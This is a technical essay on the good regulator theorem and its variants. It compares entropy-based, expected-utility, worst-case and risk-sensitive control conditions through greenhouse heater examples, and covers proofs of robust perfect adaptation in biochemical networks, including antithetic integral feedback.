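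Entropy also doesn't depend on the size of an error. Suppose one greenhouse is at 19.9°C on half of all nights and 20.1°C on the rest, while another is at 20°C on 999 nights in 1,000 and −20°C on the remaining one. The temperature has an entropy of 1 bit in the first greenhouse and only 0.0114 bits in the second. But the root-mean-square deviation from 20°C is 0.1°C in the first and about 1.3°C in the second, and only the first always stays between 19°C and 21°C.

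The best regulator can also depend on p(S). Suppose one state always leads to outcome a, another always leads to b, and in a third the regulator can choose between them. If the states have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, choosing a gives an entropy of 0.88 bits and choosing b gives 0.97, so a is better. If the first two probabilities are swapped, b is better. In each case the regulator should choose the more common outcome, even if it is more harmful.

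Harwood writes that changing p(S) does not change the optimal regulator. This is true of his example because the regulator can produce the same outcome in every state, and a constant outcome has zero entropy under any distribution that covers the same states. Conant and Ashby describe the general case, noting that if the statistics of S drift slowly, the best mapping drifts too, so the regulator must be a time-varying model.

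### What a rare failure costs

Suppose a regulator produces the same outcome in every state except one, which has probability p. The entropy is then

H(Z) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

When p is small, the last term is about 1.44p, so the total is about p × (log₂(1/p) + 1.44). For the one-burner heater, p is 0.001, so the two terms are about 0.0100 and 0.0014 bits, and their sum is about 0.0114 bits.

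Expected loss grows in proportion to the failure probability p, whereas entropy grows like p log(1/p), so entropy gives rare failures relatively more weight. If a failure counts as a loss of 1, the entropy in bits is about 11 times the expected loss at p = 0.001 and about 21 times at p = 0.000001. Because the units differ, the growth in this ratio matters, not its size. Reducing the failure rate from 10% to 0.1% divides the expected loss by 100 but the entropy by only about 41.

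If any fixed tolerance is allowed, the extra weight is too small to force a regulator to handle rare states, because p log(1/p) tends to zero as p does. With a tolerance of 0.01 bits above the minimum, a regulator that otherwise keeps the outcome constant can fail in any one state whose probability is at most about 0.00086. The tolerance also weakens the lemma. A two-burner heater whose second burner lights on only half of frosty nights produces two outcomes from the same state, which exact optimality forbids, but the outcome entropy is only 0.0062 bits, which is within the tolerance.

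Unlike a tail-weighted condition, entropy gives extra weight to rare outcomes rather than to rare disturbances or large losses. Suppose disease kills the crop on 10% of nights, whatever the weather, so death is no longer a rare outcome. Removing the second burner now raises the expected loss by 0.0009 and the entropy by 0.0028 bits, so the increase in entropy is about 3 times the increase in loss instead of 11 times. If the crop already died on most nights, additional deaths would lower the entropy.

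### Expected utility and a limited memory

Wentworth's repairs replace entropy with expected utility, which depends on how good or bad each outcome is. They also give the regulator an observation X in place of the state itself. After observing x, an optimal regulator chooses the action r that maximises

Σ P(s|x) × U(r, s), summed over all states s

where U(r, s) is the utility of taking action r in state s. The observation enters this problem only through the posterior P(S|x), the distribution of the state given the observation. Two observations with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and using different actions for them would be unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator's action is thus a function of the posterior.

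This result averages over the states compatible with an observation, and it applies to every observation with positive probability. A wrong action after observation x lowers average utility by P(x) times the shortfall in that case, without entropy's logarithmic factor.

The conclusion is only about behaviour, since a regulator that acts as if it calculated the posterior could be a lookup table from observations to actions. To reach a conclusion about what a regulator contains, Wentworth adds a memory. The regulator observes X, stores a summary M, and then receives further information Y before it acts. Y determines the "game", meaning how actions and states lead to outcomes. Wentworth requires the regulator to play optimally while storing as little information as possible. He also requires the set of games to be rich enough that, for any two observations with different posteriors, the optimal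 strategy differs between them in at least one game.

Under these conditions M must encode exactly the posterior. M must distinguish any two observations with different posteriors, because some game requires different play after each. When the posteriors are the same, the same play is optimal in every game, so distinguishing the observations would waste memory.

The greenhouse example shows how much this depends on exact optimality. Suppose the evening forecast rules out frost on 49 days in 50 and gives a 5% chance of frost on the remaining day, which again makes frost a one-in-1,000 event. A hardy crop needs only one burner even in frost, while a tender crop dies in frost without the second. The heater must store something about the forecast before learning which crop the greenhouse holds. Lighting the second burner costs 0.01 in fuel, on a scale where losing the crop costs 1. It is worth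 lighting only for a tender crop under a 5% forecast, where it reduces the expected cost from 0.05 to 0.01. An optimal heater must therefore store which forecast it received.

Suppose the crop is tender on one night in ten, independently of the forecast. A heater with no memory that always lights one burner then has an average cost only 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.00008, above the optimum. Wentworth's theorem averages over observations, states and games, while its "for every" applies to pairs of observations with different posteriors. The memory must distinguish such a pair only if some game that separates them has positive probability, and the less probable that game is, the less ignoring the distinction adds to the average cost.

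### Noisy observation with entropy

Wentworth wasn't sure whether the result about posteriors also holds for entropy. A regulator maximizing expected utility can choose its action for each observation separately. But entropy depends on the pooled distribution of outcomes, so the best action after one observation can depend on what the regulator does after others. Harwood's later post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves that the result holds for entropy, even when the outcome depends randomly on the action and state.

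The proof uses concavity again. If the regulator randomises between two actions after observing x, the distribution of Z is a mixture of the two that would result from always taking one action or always taking the other after x. If these differ, at least one has lower entropy than the mixture. The same argument applies when two observations have the same posterior but lead to different actions, because together they are equivalent to a single observation with a randomised response. So the simplest optimal regulator is again a function of the posterior.

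The success condition uses a single entropy to average over the observations, the hidden state and the noise in the outcome. The conclusion applies to every observation with positive probability. Harwood stresses that the conclusion describes the regulator's behaviour and implies nothing about its internal structure.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses no probabilities. The agent and environment are deterministic and take turns. The agent acts, the environment changes and returns a sensor value, and the agent updates its state. An observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of the agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, which is a non-empty subset that is closed, meaning that the system never leaves it once inside.

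For each state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur alongside it in the regulating set, and treat the list as what the agent believes possible. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update consistently. After each action and sensor value, the new list includes every environment state that the old list and the new evidence allow. It may also include others, as if the agent had forgotten something. Every state on the list also satisfies the goal. They also prove the converse, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it this way.

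The model may be trivial, and Virgo and colleagues use this to explain simulated organisms that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. Attributing beliefs is more informative for a detective who eliminates suspects, because the detective's beliefs change with the evidence.

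This theorem's condition must hold, without averaging, for every joint state in the regulating set and at all later times, but the observer chooses the set, which may be small. If frost recurs in every possible course of the weather, the one-burner heater has no regulating set, whether frost comes once in ten nights or once in a million. If the weather could also follow a separate cycle without frost, that cycle would provide a regulating set and the heater would meet the condition. Virgo and colleagues say that extending the theorem to random systems is not obvious.

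*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) replaces the distribution over disturbances with a single record of what happened. The score is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the record, and a regulator is good if it makes that program shorter than it would be without regulation. If the crop dies on one night in a record of 1,000, specifying which night takes about 10 bits, close to the 11.4 bits the entropy formula gives for 1,000 nights. If no frost occurs during the record, the missing burner has no effect on the score.

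Ruffini proves that if regulation shortens the description by Δ bits, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), where M is the information the two share. The probabilities come from a prior that favours short programs, so a regulator that shares little information with its world becomes unlikely as Δ grows, but not impossible. Δ also depends on what is recorded. Without heat the crop dies every night, which is as easy to describe as a crop that always survives, so even the two-burner heater has a Δ near zero. Ruffini advises choosing a quantity that is not already simple without regulation, which in a greenhouse could be the temperature.

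## Average-cost and worst-case controller design compared

Control engineers use two costs that, unlike entropy and description length, depend on the size of an error. The H2 cost is an average over random disturbances, and the H-infinity cost is a maximum over all disturbances with a given energy. Both apply to the same linear systems, so the resulting controllers are easy to compare. In the example below, only one controller exactly minimizes the average cost, and it contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics. As the disturbance becomes rarer, the copy remains but its effect shrinks. A controller can achieve the lowest worst-case cost without the copy.

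### The two norms

Suppose a stable linear system turns a disturbance w into an error z. Its frequency response G(iω) describes how it scales and shifts a sinusoid of frequency ω. With one input and one output, the norms are:

H2 norm: ‖G‖₂ = √[(1/2π) ∫ |G(iω)|² dω], integrated over all frequencies

H-infinity norm: ‖G‖∞ = the largest |G(iω)| over all frequencies

The squared H2 norm is the mean squared error when the disturbance w is white noise of unit intensity, which has equal power at every frequency. The squared H-infinity norm is the largest possible ratio of error energy to disturbance energy, where a signal's energy is the integral of its square over time. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle et al., 1989) also describes the squared H2 norm as the error energy that follows a unit impulse.

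A narrow band of frequencies can play the same role as a rare case. Suppose a system amplifies sinusoids between 1 and 1.001 radians per second tenfold and blocks all others. Its squared H2 norm is only about 0.03, because white noise has little power in that band, but its H-infinity norm is 10.

H-infinity control began with Zames's *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981). Earlier optimal designs assumed a disturbance with one known power spectrum, or a random process with known covariances. Zames objected that in many practical problems an engineer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio design, for example, the disturbance is often one of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz, and designing for these is a different problem from designing for a single wide-band signal covering the same range.

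### A controller that copies the disturbance

An H2-optimal controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state of the plant and the disturbance, with a feedback law that treats the estimate as exact. The Kalman filter runs a simulation and corrects it with each new measurement. Real disturbances are seldom white, so engineers model them as the output of a shaping filter and include that filter in the simulation. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the shaping filter's input can be either white noise or any signal of bounded energy, so the same model works for both average-cost and worst-case design.

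In the simplest example, y is the deviation of a greenhouse's temperature from its target, u is the effect of the heating, and d is a disturbance that decays at rate a:

Disturbance: ḋ = −ad + w

Output: y = u + d

Measurement: m = y + n

Here w and n are independent white noises with intensities Q and R. The aim is to minimise the mean square of y, and heating costs nothing. A controller that knew d would set u = −d. The actual controller sets u = −d̂, where d̂ is its estimate of d. Since it knows its own output u, it can subtract this from the measurement to get m − u = d + n. The Kalman filter for d is then

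dd̂/dt = −ad̂ + L(m − u − d̂)

The first term simulates the disturbance's decay and the second corrects the simulation. The gain L depends on P, the variance of the estimation error, which in the steady state satisfies

0 = −2aP + Q − P²/R, with L = P/R

The positive solution gives L = √(a² + Q/R) − a. Because u = −d̂, the last two terms in the filter's bracket cancel, leaving dd̂/dt = −ad̂ + Lm. In transfer-function form, the controller is

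u = −L/(s + a) × m

This is a leaky integrator with a pole at −a, the same pole as the disturbance. If the noises are Gaussian, no other controller does as well. The estimation error is then uncorrelated with anything the controller can compute from its measurements, so the mean square of y is P plus the mean square of u + d̂, and the second term is zero only when u = −d̂.

The loop leaves a fraction a/(a + L) = a/√(a² + Q/R) of a constant disturbance uncorrected. The controller therefore contains the disturbance's pole whenever Q is above zero, but the amount it corrects depends on Q/R.

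### What happens when jumps are rare

Suppose d changes by sudden jumps of size h, upward or downward with equal probability, at an average rate of λ per minute. The mean squared error of a linear controller depends on the jumps only through λh², so this product takes the place of Q. With a = 0.1 per minute, R = 1 and jumps of 1°C, the best linear controllers are:

| Q | Average time between jumps | Gain L | Fraction of a constant disturbance left | Mean squared error | Mean squared error without control |
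|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 0.905 | 0.10 | 0.905 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 minutes | 0.041 | 0.71 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | about a week | 0.0005 | 0.995 | 0.000499 | 0.0005 |

The controller has the same form in every row, but it does almost nothing when jumps are weekly. Its gain is low because a higher gain would feed measurement noise into the temperature all week to correct a disturbance that lasts a few tens of minutes. Switching the controller off raises the mean squared error by 0.25%, so a success condition that tolerates that increase forces no structure.

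Even when jumps are frequent, the controller doesn't have to copy the pole if a small increase in error is acceptable. At Q = 1, a pure integrator with a gain of 0.9 has its pole at 0 instead of −0.1, and its mean squared error is 0.95, which is 5% above the minimum.

The result changes if the jumps never fade. As a approaches 0, L approaches √(Q/R) and the controller becomes an exact integrator, which eventually removes all of a constant disturbance for any positive Q. Without decay, the jumps accumulate into a random walk whose variance grows without limit. If a linear controller always left a fixed fraction of this disturbance uncorrected, its error would also grow without limit. The controller must therefore contain an exact integrator to keep the long-run mean squared error finite, however rare the jumps are. With the bounded disturbances of the internal model principle, by contrast,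 allowing a small error was enough to make the integrator unnecessary.

Rarity affects the controller's speed instead. The optimal integrator's time constant is √(R/Q), which is 1 minute at Q = 1 and 100 minutes at Q = 0.0001. The argument also applies only to long runs. If d starts at zero, Q = 0.0001 and there is no control, the mean square of d over the first 1,000 minutes is 0.05, so a short trial would barely penalise a missing integrator.

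A nonlinear controller can do much better when jumps are rare but large. Jumps of 10°C once in a million minutes also give Q = 0.0001, so the best linear controller is the same nearly idle one as before. But the measurement noise, averaged over a minute, has a standard deviation of only 1°C, so a 10°C jump stands out clearly. A nonlinear controller could do nothing until a one-minute average moved by more than 6°C, then apply a correction that decays at rate a. It would usually respond within two minutes and remove more than half of the mean squared error, whereas the linear controller removes 0.25%. The nonlinear controller still needs the disturbance's decay rate to time the correction. The fading gain is thus a property of linear controllers, or of Gaussian noise, for which linear controllers are optimal.

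### Replacing frequency with a bound on size

An H-infinity design does not use the rate λ. Its success condition is

energy of y ≤ γ² × (energy of w / Q + energy of n / R), for all w and n of finite energy

Q and R are now weights that represent how large a disturbance or measurement error the designer wants to guard against. A push of 1°C per minute that lasts one minute has an energy of 1, whether it comes every minute or once a week, so a designer who takes Q from this energy sets Q = 1 in both cases.

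Doyle and colleagues showed that the H-infinity controller resembles the H2 controller. They treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the disturbance to increase the error and the other chooses the control to reduce it. In the solution, the worst disturbance is a linear function of the state. The H-infinity controller estimates the control that would be best with full information, assuming the worst disturbance is acting. Setting that disturbance to zero gives the H2 controller, which the H-infinity controller approaches as γ grows without limit.

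In the greenhouse example, a controller with full information could cancel d at no cost, so the worst disturbance is zero and only the filter's gain changes. Goel and Hassibi (2021), in *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control*, give formulas for an H-infinity filter that has the same form as a Kalman filter but a different equation for P. Here that equation is

0 = −2aP + Q − P²(1/R − 1/γ²), with L = P/R

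The lowest γ² for which a solution exists is QR/(Q + a²R), and the controller gain L is then Q/(aR). With Q = R = 1 and a = 0.1, the largest energy gain is 0.99 and L is 10. The controller is again a leaky integrator with a pole at −a, and it leaves 1% of a constant disturbance uncancelled.

The high gain increases the mean squared error in ordinary conditions. The next table gives this error when 1°C jumps actually come once a week, and the largest energy gain when Q = R = 1. For a leaky integrator with gain L, these are (0.0001 + L²)/(2(0.1 + L)) and (1 + L²)/(0.1 + L)².

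| Controller | Gain L | Mean squared error with weekly jumps | Largest energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0005 | 100 |
| H2, designed for weekly jumps | 0.0005 | 0.000499 | 99 |
| H2, designed for a jump every minute | 0.905 | 0.41 | 1.8 |
| H-infinity | 10 | 4.95 | 0.99 |

The H-infinity controller's mean squared error is nearly 10,000 times that of no control, and almost all of it is measurement noise that the controller feeds into the temperature. But the controller also reduces the largest energy gain by a factor of 100. The H2 controller in the third row provides most of that protection with one-twelfth of the H-infinity controller's mean squared error, and its largest energy gain is less than twice the H-infinity controller's.

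The most damaging input in this table is a long, steady push combined with a steady sensor error, rather than a sudden jump, because the energy gain is highest at zero frequency. A worst-case guarantee protects against the worst signals in the chosen class, which may not be the rare events the designer had in mind.

The H-infinity condition does not require the controller to copy the pole either. The rule u = −100m has no memory, yet its largest energy gain is (100 + 100²)/101², which is also 0.99. The condition does require a high loop gain at low frequencies. To keep the largest energy gain at 2 or less, any linear controller must have a loop gain of magnitude at least 8.1 at zero frequency. The average-case condition rules out the memoryless rule, because ideal white measurement noise has infinite power and the rule passes nearly all of it to the output. Doyle and colleagues prove in general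 that the H2-optimal controller is unique, whereas a family of controllers meets any H-infinity bound looser than the tightest possible one.

### Risk-sensitive control

Risk-sensitive control connects the two designs through one parameter. Jacobson introduced its cost in 1973, and Whittle later extended the theory to controllers with noisy measurements. In the notation of *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022), the cost over a long run of length T is

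J = (2γ²/T) × log E[exp(C/(2γ²))]

where C is the total squared error during the run and E is the expectation over Gaussian noise. When γ is large, expanding the logarithm gives

J ≈ (1/T) × [E(C) + Var(C)/(4γ²)]

The first term is the ordinary average cost. The second penalises variation in cost between runs, so high-cost runs get more weight than their frequency alone would give them, as they do under a tail-weighted condition. As γ grows without limit, the penalty vanishes and the optimal controller becomes the H2 controller.

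At low γ, the cost becomes infinite for some controllers. In the greenhouse example, J is finite only if γ² is at least the controller's largest energy gain. The H2 controller for Q = 1 has a largest gain of 1.8, so its risk-sensitive cost is infinite at any γ² below that, even though its average cost is the lowest possible. Minimising J therefore limits the worst-case gain, which *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) describes as an implicit H-infinity constraint. If γ is too low, no controller has a finite cost.

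Glover and Doyle established the exact link in 1988. As Doyle and colleagues report, the standard H-infinity controller for a given γ is the steady-state version of Whittle's risk-sensitive controller. In the greenhouse example, both have the gain

L = (Q/R) / (a + √(a² + Q/R − Q/γ²))

With Q = R = 1, the H2 design, where 1/γ² is 0, has a gain of 0.905. The gain rises to 1.23 when 1/γ² is 0.5 and to 5 when 1/γ² is 1. It reaches 10 in the H-infinity design, where 1/γ² is at its limit of 1.01.

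For weekly jumps, however, every controller in the family barely responds. With Q = 0.0001, the gain rises only from 0.0005 to 0.001 as γ falls to its lowest possible value, and the controller still leaves 99% of a constant disturbance. The exponential gives extra weight to high-cost runs, but the Gaussian model treats rare jumps as small, steady noise. To protect against the jumps, the designer must also raise Q, as in the H-infinity design above, or model the jumps explicitly.

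### Average-optimal controllers have no guaranteed margins

The H2 cost averages over noise but assumes the plant's parameters are known exactly. A stability margin measures how far those parameters can be wrong before the loop becomes unstable. Under standard assumptions, an average-optimal controller that observes the full state has good margins. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* lists a gain margin from one half to infinity and a phase margin of 60 degrees. This gain margin means the control gain can halve, or grow by any factor, without making the loop unstable.

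Engineers wanted to know whether any such guarantee survives when the controller must estimate the state with a Kalman filter. The whole abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, is "There are none." LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control is the H2 design in its usual stochastic form. Doyle's counterexample is an unstable plant with two state variables, one input and one noisy measurement. Let q be the weight on the state in the cost, σ the intensity of the noise that drives the plant, and k the ratio of the true control gain to the assumed one. The optimal feedback and filter gains depend on

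f = 2 + √(4 + q) and g = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Stability requires that two coefficients of the closed loop's characteristic polynomial be positive:

f + g − 4 + 2(k − 1)fg > 0

1 + (1 − k)fg > 0

The nominal value k = 1 satisfies both. When q = σ = 1, the product fg is about 17.9, so k must lie between about 0.88 and 1.056. When q = σ = 1,000, k must lie between about 0.97 and 1.0009, so an actuator 0.1% stronger than the design assumed makes the loop unstable. Larger values of q and σ can make the margin as small as desired.

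Doyle added that open-loop stable plants can have the same problem, so an unstable plant is not the cause. The greenhouse loop stays stable for every positive k because its closed-loop pole is at −(a + kL), but optimality alone does not guarantee this. The controller in Doyle's example contains a correct model of the nominal plant and has the lowest average cost on it, yet it can fail completely on a slightly different plant. The linear internal model theorem avoids this problem by requiring robustness to small parameter changes in its success condition.

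### Mixed and regret-optimal designs

A mixed design minimises average cost subject to a limit on the worst case. The designer can use different weights for the two parts. In the greenhouse, the designer could assume weekly jumps for the average cost and keep Q = 1 for the energy limit. If the largest energy gain is limited to 10, the best leaky integrator with its pole at −a has a gain of 0.22 and a mean squared error of 0.078, compared with 4.95 for the H-infinity controller.

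In most problems, both criteria are nonconvex functions of the controller's parameters, so a method that follows the gradient could stop at a poor solution. In *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control*, Pai, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) proved that every point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum in a standard version of the problem, in which the controller observes the full state and the cost is an upper bound on the H2 cost. When the average and worst-case criteria use the same error signal, there is exactly one such point. When they use different signals, there may be none, but one exists if the worst-case limit is loose enough. *Mixed H2/H∞-Policy Learning Synthesis* (2023) notes that risk-sensitive control with full observation is equivalent to a mixed design.

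Regret-optimal control minimises worst-case regret, which is the extra cost a controller incurs compared with a clairvoyant controller that knows all future disturbances. Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, take the worst case over all disturbances with at most one unit of energy. A disturbance that even the clairvoyant controller handles badly counts for less than it does in H-infinity design, which uses the full cost. The regret-optimal controller is the H2 feedback law plus a correction that depends on past disturbances.

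Sabag and colleagues conclude that this controller generally comes close to the best value on both the average and the worst-case measure. Their results for three benchmark plants support this fully for only one of them:

| Plant | Measure | H2 | Regret-optimal | H-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Average cost | 16,100 | 18,800 | 1,410,000 |
| Aircraft | Worst-case gain | 2,720,000 | 2,280,000 | 2,190,000 |
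| Helicopter | Average cost | 1.09 | 71.9 | 131 |
| Helicopter | Worst-case gain | 311 | 161 | 131 |
| Chemical reactor | Average cost | 262 | 3,380 | 4,400 |
| Chemical reactor | Worst-case gain | 14,600 | 5,300 | 4,360 |

On the aircraft, the regret-optimal controller is within 17% of the best average cost and 4% of the best worst-case gain. Its average cost is 66 times the lowest possible on the helicopter and 13 times the lowest possible on the reactor. In a separate simulation of a Boeing 747, the H2 controller had the lowest cost under white noise, the regret-optimal controller had the lowest cost when the noise included a small constant component, and the H-infinity controller had the lowest cost when that component had twice the power.

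The clairvoyant benchmark is harder to define when a controller has only noisy measurements. Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control*, proved that no clairvoyant controller in this setting has the lowest cost for every combination of disturbance and noise. They used the one with the lowest average cost as their benchmark, so their worst-case criterion depends on an average.

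Another approach averages over the noise but takes the worst case over its unknown distribution. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) assumes only that the noise's mean and variance are bounded. It defines regret as the controller's expected cost minus the expected cost of the best controller that knows the true distribution but not the future.

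Suppose the greenhouse's designer knows only that Q is between 0 and 1. Minimising the highest expected cost means designing for Q = 1, which gives a gain of 0.905. If no jumps ever occur, the mean squared error is 0.41 above the minimum. Among leaky integrators with the same pole, minimising the highest regret gives a gain of 0.45. The mean squared error is then 0.19 above the minimum at both Q = 0 and Q = 1, and the excess is smaller for every value in between. This controller leaves 18% of a constant disturbance uncorrected, however rare the jumps are.

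## Proofs about adaptation in biochemical networks, with and without noise

An engineer can calculate and set the gains of the greenhouse controllers above. Cells have less control over their reaction rates, which change with temperature, stress and competition for shared molecules. Even so, some quantities inside cells return to a fixed level, the set-point, after a lasting disturbance. Biologists call this robust perfect adaptation when the return is exact and doesn't depend on fine-tuned parameters.

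Without noise, exact adaptation to constant disturbances requires an integrator, as the internal model principle predicts. In a cell with few molecules, random reactions keep every quantity fluctuating, so success can only mean that an average returns to the set-point. This average-case condition requires more structure than the noise-free condition, because it must still hold for every network and every parameter value.

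### Integral feedback in a cell

When the concentration of an attractant rises and stays high, a swimming bacterium turns less often for a while and then returns to its usual rate. Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler showed that this return stays precise even when the amounts of the proteins involved change dramatically. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) proved that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback, and argued that robust perfect adaptation requires it in some form.

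A small example shows why. Suppose a cell makes a protein X at rate u, and X decays at rate γX:

dX/dt = u − γX

The cell can hold X at the set-point X* only if the production rate settles at γX*, which differs for each γ. Like a car's cruise control on a slope, the cell needs an integrator to maintain that rate once the error is zero. The simplest integrator is a state z with dz/dt = X* − X.

*Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks* (Xiao and Doyle, 2018) shows that a cell cannot use the concentration of one substance as z. One difficulty is that X would have to remove the substance at a rate that doesn't depend on how much of it remains, but no reaction can do this once the substance has run out. The cell must encode the integral less directly.

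### Two kinds of module for one input

In 2009, Ma and colleagues exhaustively searched three-node networks by computer and found only two designs that adapt. Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, proved that larger networks use the same two mechanisms. Every network that adapts its output to one input consists of "opposer" modules, "balancer" modules or both, possibly with other parts embedded in them.

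An opposer module is a feedback loop. In a simple case, X promotes the production of a substance O, O slows the production of X, and an enzyme working at full capacity removes O at a constant rate:

dO/dt = k₁X − k₂

In the steady state X = k₂/k₁, whatever the input to X, and O holds the integral of the error.

A balancer module sends the input along at least two parallel routes whose effects cancel. Suppose an input I promotes the production of both B and C, and B helps to remove C:

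dB/dt = k₁I − k₂B

dC/dt = k₃I − k₄BC

If I doubles, B eventually doubles too, so the production and removal of C both double and C returns to C* = k₂k₃/(k₁k₄). There is no visible feedback loop from C, but the combination z = k₃B − k₁C obeys

dz/dt = k₁k₄B(C − C*)

So z accumulates the error in C, weighted by B, and the integrator appears after a change of coordinates.

Araujo and Liotta's proof starts from the fact that perfect adaptation makes the output's steady-state response to the input zero, so a determinant must be zero for every input level. Each term in the determinant combines a route from input to output with feedback loops and single-node effects. The terms split into minimal groups that each sum to zero. A group with one term sums to zero only if an opposer makes that term zero, while a group with several non-zero terms requires parallel routes that cancel.

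Requiring adaptation at every input level rules out accidental successes. For example, a network whose output rises and then falls as the input grows has zero response at the peak, but not elsewhere. Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures*, add that the classification covers networks with one input and one output under constant disturbances, and assumes stability.

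They also point out that Ma's search accepted almost perfect adaptation. In the opposer above, a realistic enzyme removes O at rate k₂O/(K + O), which is nearly constant only if O is much larger than K. With K = 0.01, X changes by only 0.9% as O rises from 1 to 10. A cell can therefore adapt to within a small tolerance with an approximate integrator.

### Adaptation that depends on only two rate constants

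The balancer adapts to I, but its set-point changes with each of its four rate constants. *Universal structural requirements for maximal robust perfect adaptation in biomolecular networks* (Gupta and Khammash, 2022) characterises networks that are robust to as many parameters as possible. In these networks, the output's steady state depends on the rate constants of only two reactions.

Hirono, Gupta and Khammash (2023), in *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, restate and extend this theorem. A stable, noise-free network has the property if and only if it meets two conditions:

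- Some weighted total of its concentrations, z, is unaffected by every reaction except those two. One reaction raises z by a fixed amount κ each time it occurs, and the other lowers it by 1.
- The ratio of the two reactions' rates, r₂/r₁, depends only on the output's concentration and the two rate constants.

The total z then obeys dz/dt = κr₁ − r₂, so z is an integrator. At steady state, r₂/r₁ = κ, which fixes the output.

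One way to meet the conditions is with a substance Z that copies itself. Suppose a cell makes X at rate c and X decays at rate γX. When X meets Z, it turns into another Z at rate k₁XZ, and Z decays at rate k₂Z:

dX/dt = c − γX − k₁XZ

dZ/dt = Z(k₁X − k₂)

If c is large enough to sustain Z, X settles at k₂/k₁ whatever the values of c and γ. This requires the rates of the two reactions that change Z to depend on Z in exactly the same way. If Z decayed at rate k₂Z² instead, X would settle at k₂Z/k₁, which varies with c and γ.

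Hirono and colleagues therefore also require adaptation to persist under any change in the form of the rate laws. The two set-point reactions can then have no reactant except the output. If the output is not part of z, then z must have both positive and negative weights, an arrangement that Hirono and colleagues call antithetic. If all the weights were positive, the reaction that lowers z would have to consume a substance in z, which would be a forbidden reactant.

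Their main theorem covers every kind of adaptation in noise-free networks, including those with several inputs and outputs. In a network of five reactions, for example, a substance A enters the cell, A turns into B, B either leaves or turns into C, and C turns back into A. Changing the rate constant for A → B changes only the concentration of A. The inflow fixes the rate at which B leaves, and hence the concentration of B, which fixes the concentration of C. The flow from A to B also stays the same, because the change in A's concentration offsets the change in the rate constant.

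In general, one can take everything a parameter affects and add any other reactions that use the affected substances. Hirono and colleagues prove that this part of the network always has an index of zero. The index is the number of reactions minus the number of substances, minus the number of independent cycles in the part, plus the number of conserved quantities that involve it. If the constant for A → B changes, the part has one reaction and one substance, so the index is 1 − 1 = 0. If the constant for B → C changes instead, A and C change, and the part has three reactions, two substances and one cycle, so the index is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. Conversely, when a part contains every reaction that uses its substances and has an index of zero, everything outside it adapts to changes inside it.

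This result requires success for every form of rate law, but it excludes parameter values that cause accidental cancellations. Hirono and colleagues' software relies on the same exclusion. It puts random numbers into a matrix that describes how rates depend on concentrations, inverts the matrix and looks for zeros in the inverse. Coincidental zeros have probability zero, so the zeros it finds come from the network's structure. *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, by Araujo and Liotta, instead assumes that rates are proportional to products of concentrations. Hirono and colleagues found that many of the ways to adapt under that assumption no longer work when the rate laws can vary.

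### The antithetic motif

When a system contains few molecules, a chemical model has to count them individually. Reactions happen at random times, with average rates that depend on the current counts. If protein molecules appear and decay one at a time, no controller can hold their count at exactly 100, even without a disturbance. A biologist can instead require that the average count return to the set-point, where the average is taken over a population of identical cells or over a long time in one cell.

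Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2016), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, proposed a controller that does this with two extra species, Z₁ and Z₂, and four reactions:

- Reference: the cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ.
- Measurement: the cell makes Z₂ at rate θX, in proportion to the output.
- Comparison: one Z₁ and one Z₂ annihilate each other, at rate ηZ₁Z₂.
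- Actuation: Z₁ promotes the production of a molecule in the controlled network, at rate kZ₁.

If E denotes the average over cells, then

dE[Z₁]/dt = μ − ηE[Z₁Z₂]

dE[Z₂]/dt = θE[X] − ηE[Z₁Z₂]

The average of the product Z₁Z₂ is hard to calculate, because its own equation contains averages of more complicated products, and so on without end. But each annihilation removes one molecule of each kind, so this term disappears when we subtract the second equation from the first:

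d(E[Z₁] − E[Z₂])/dt = μ − θE[X]

If the averages converge, the left side tends to zero and E[X] tends to μ/θ. The other rates in the network don't affect this limit. The network stores the integral in the difference Z₁ − Z₂ rather than in a single species.

Briat and colleagues proved that the averages do settle for a large class of networks. When every reaction in the controlled network has a rate linear in the counts, three conditions and a technical one are enough. The three are that the network must be stable without the controller, the output must respond to the molecule that Z₁ produces, and the set-point must be high enough to reach. The last of these is necessary because the controller can only add molecules. The distribution of counts then converges to the same limit from every starting state, for all positive values of k and η. In the long run, the time average in any single cell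 equals the population average.

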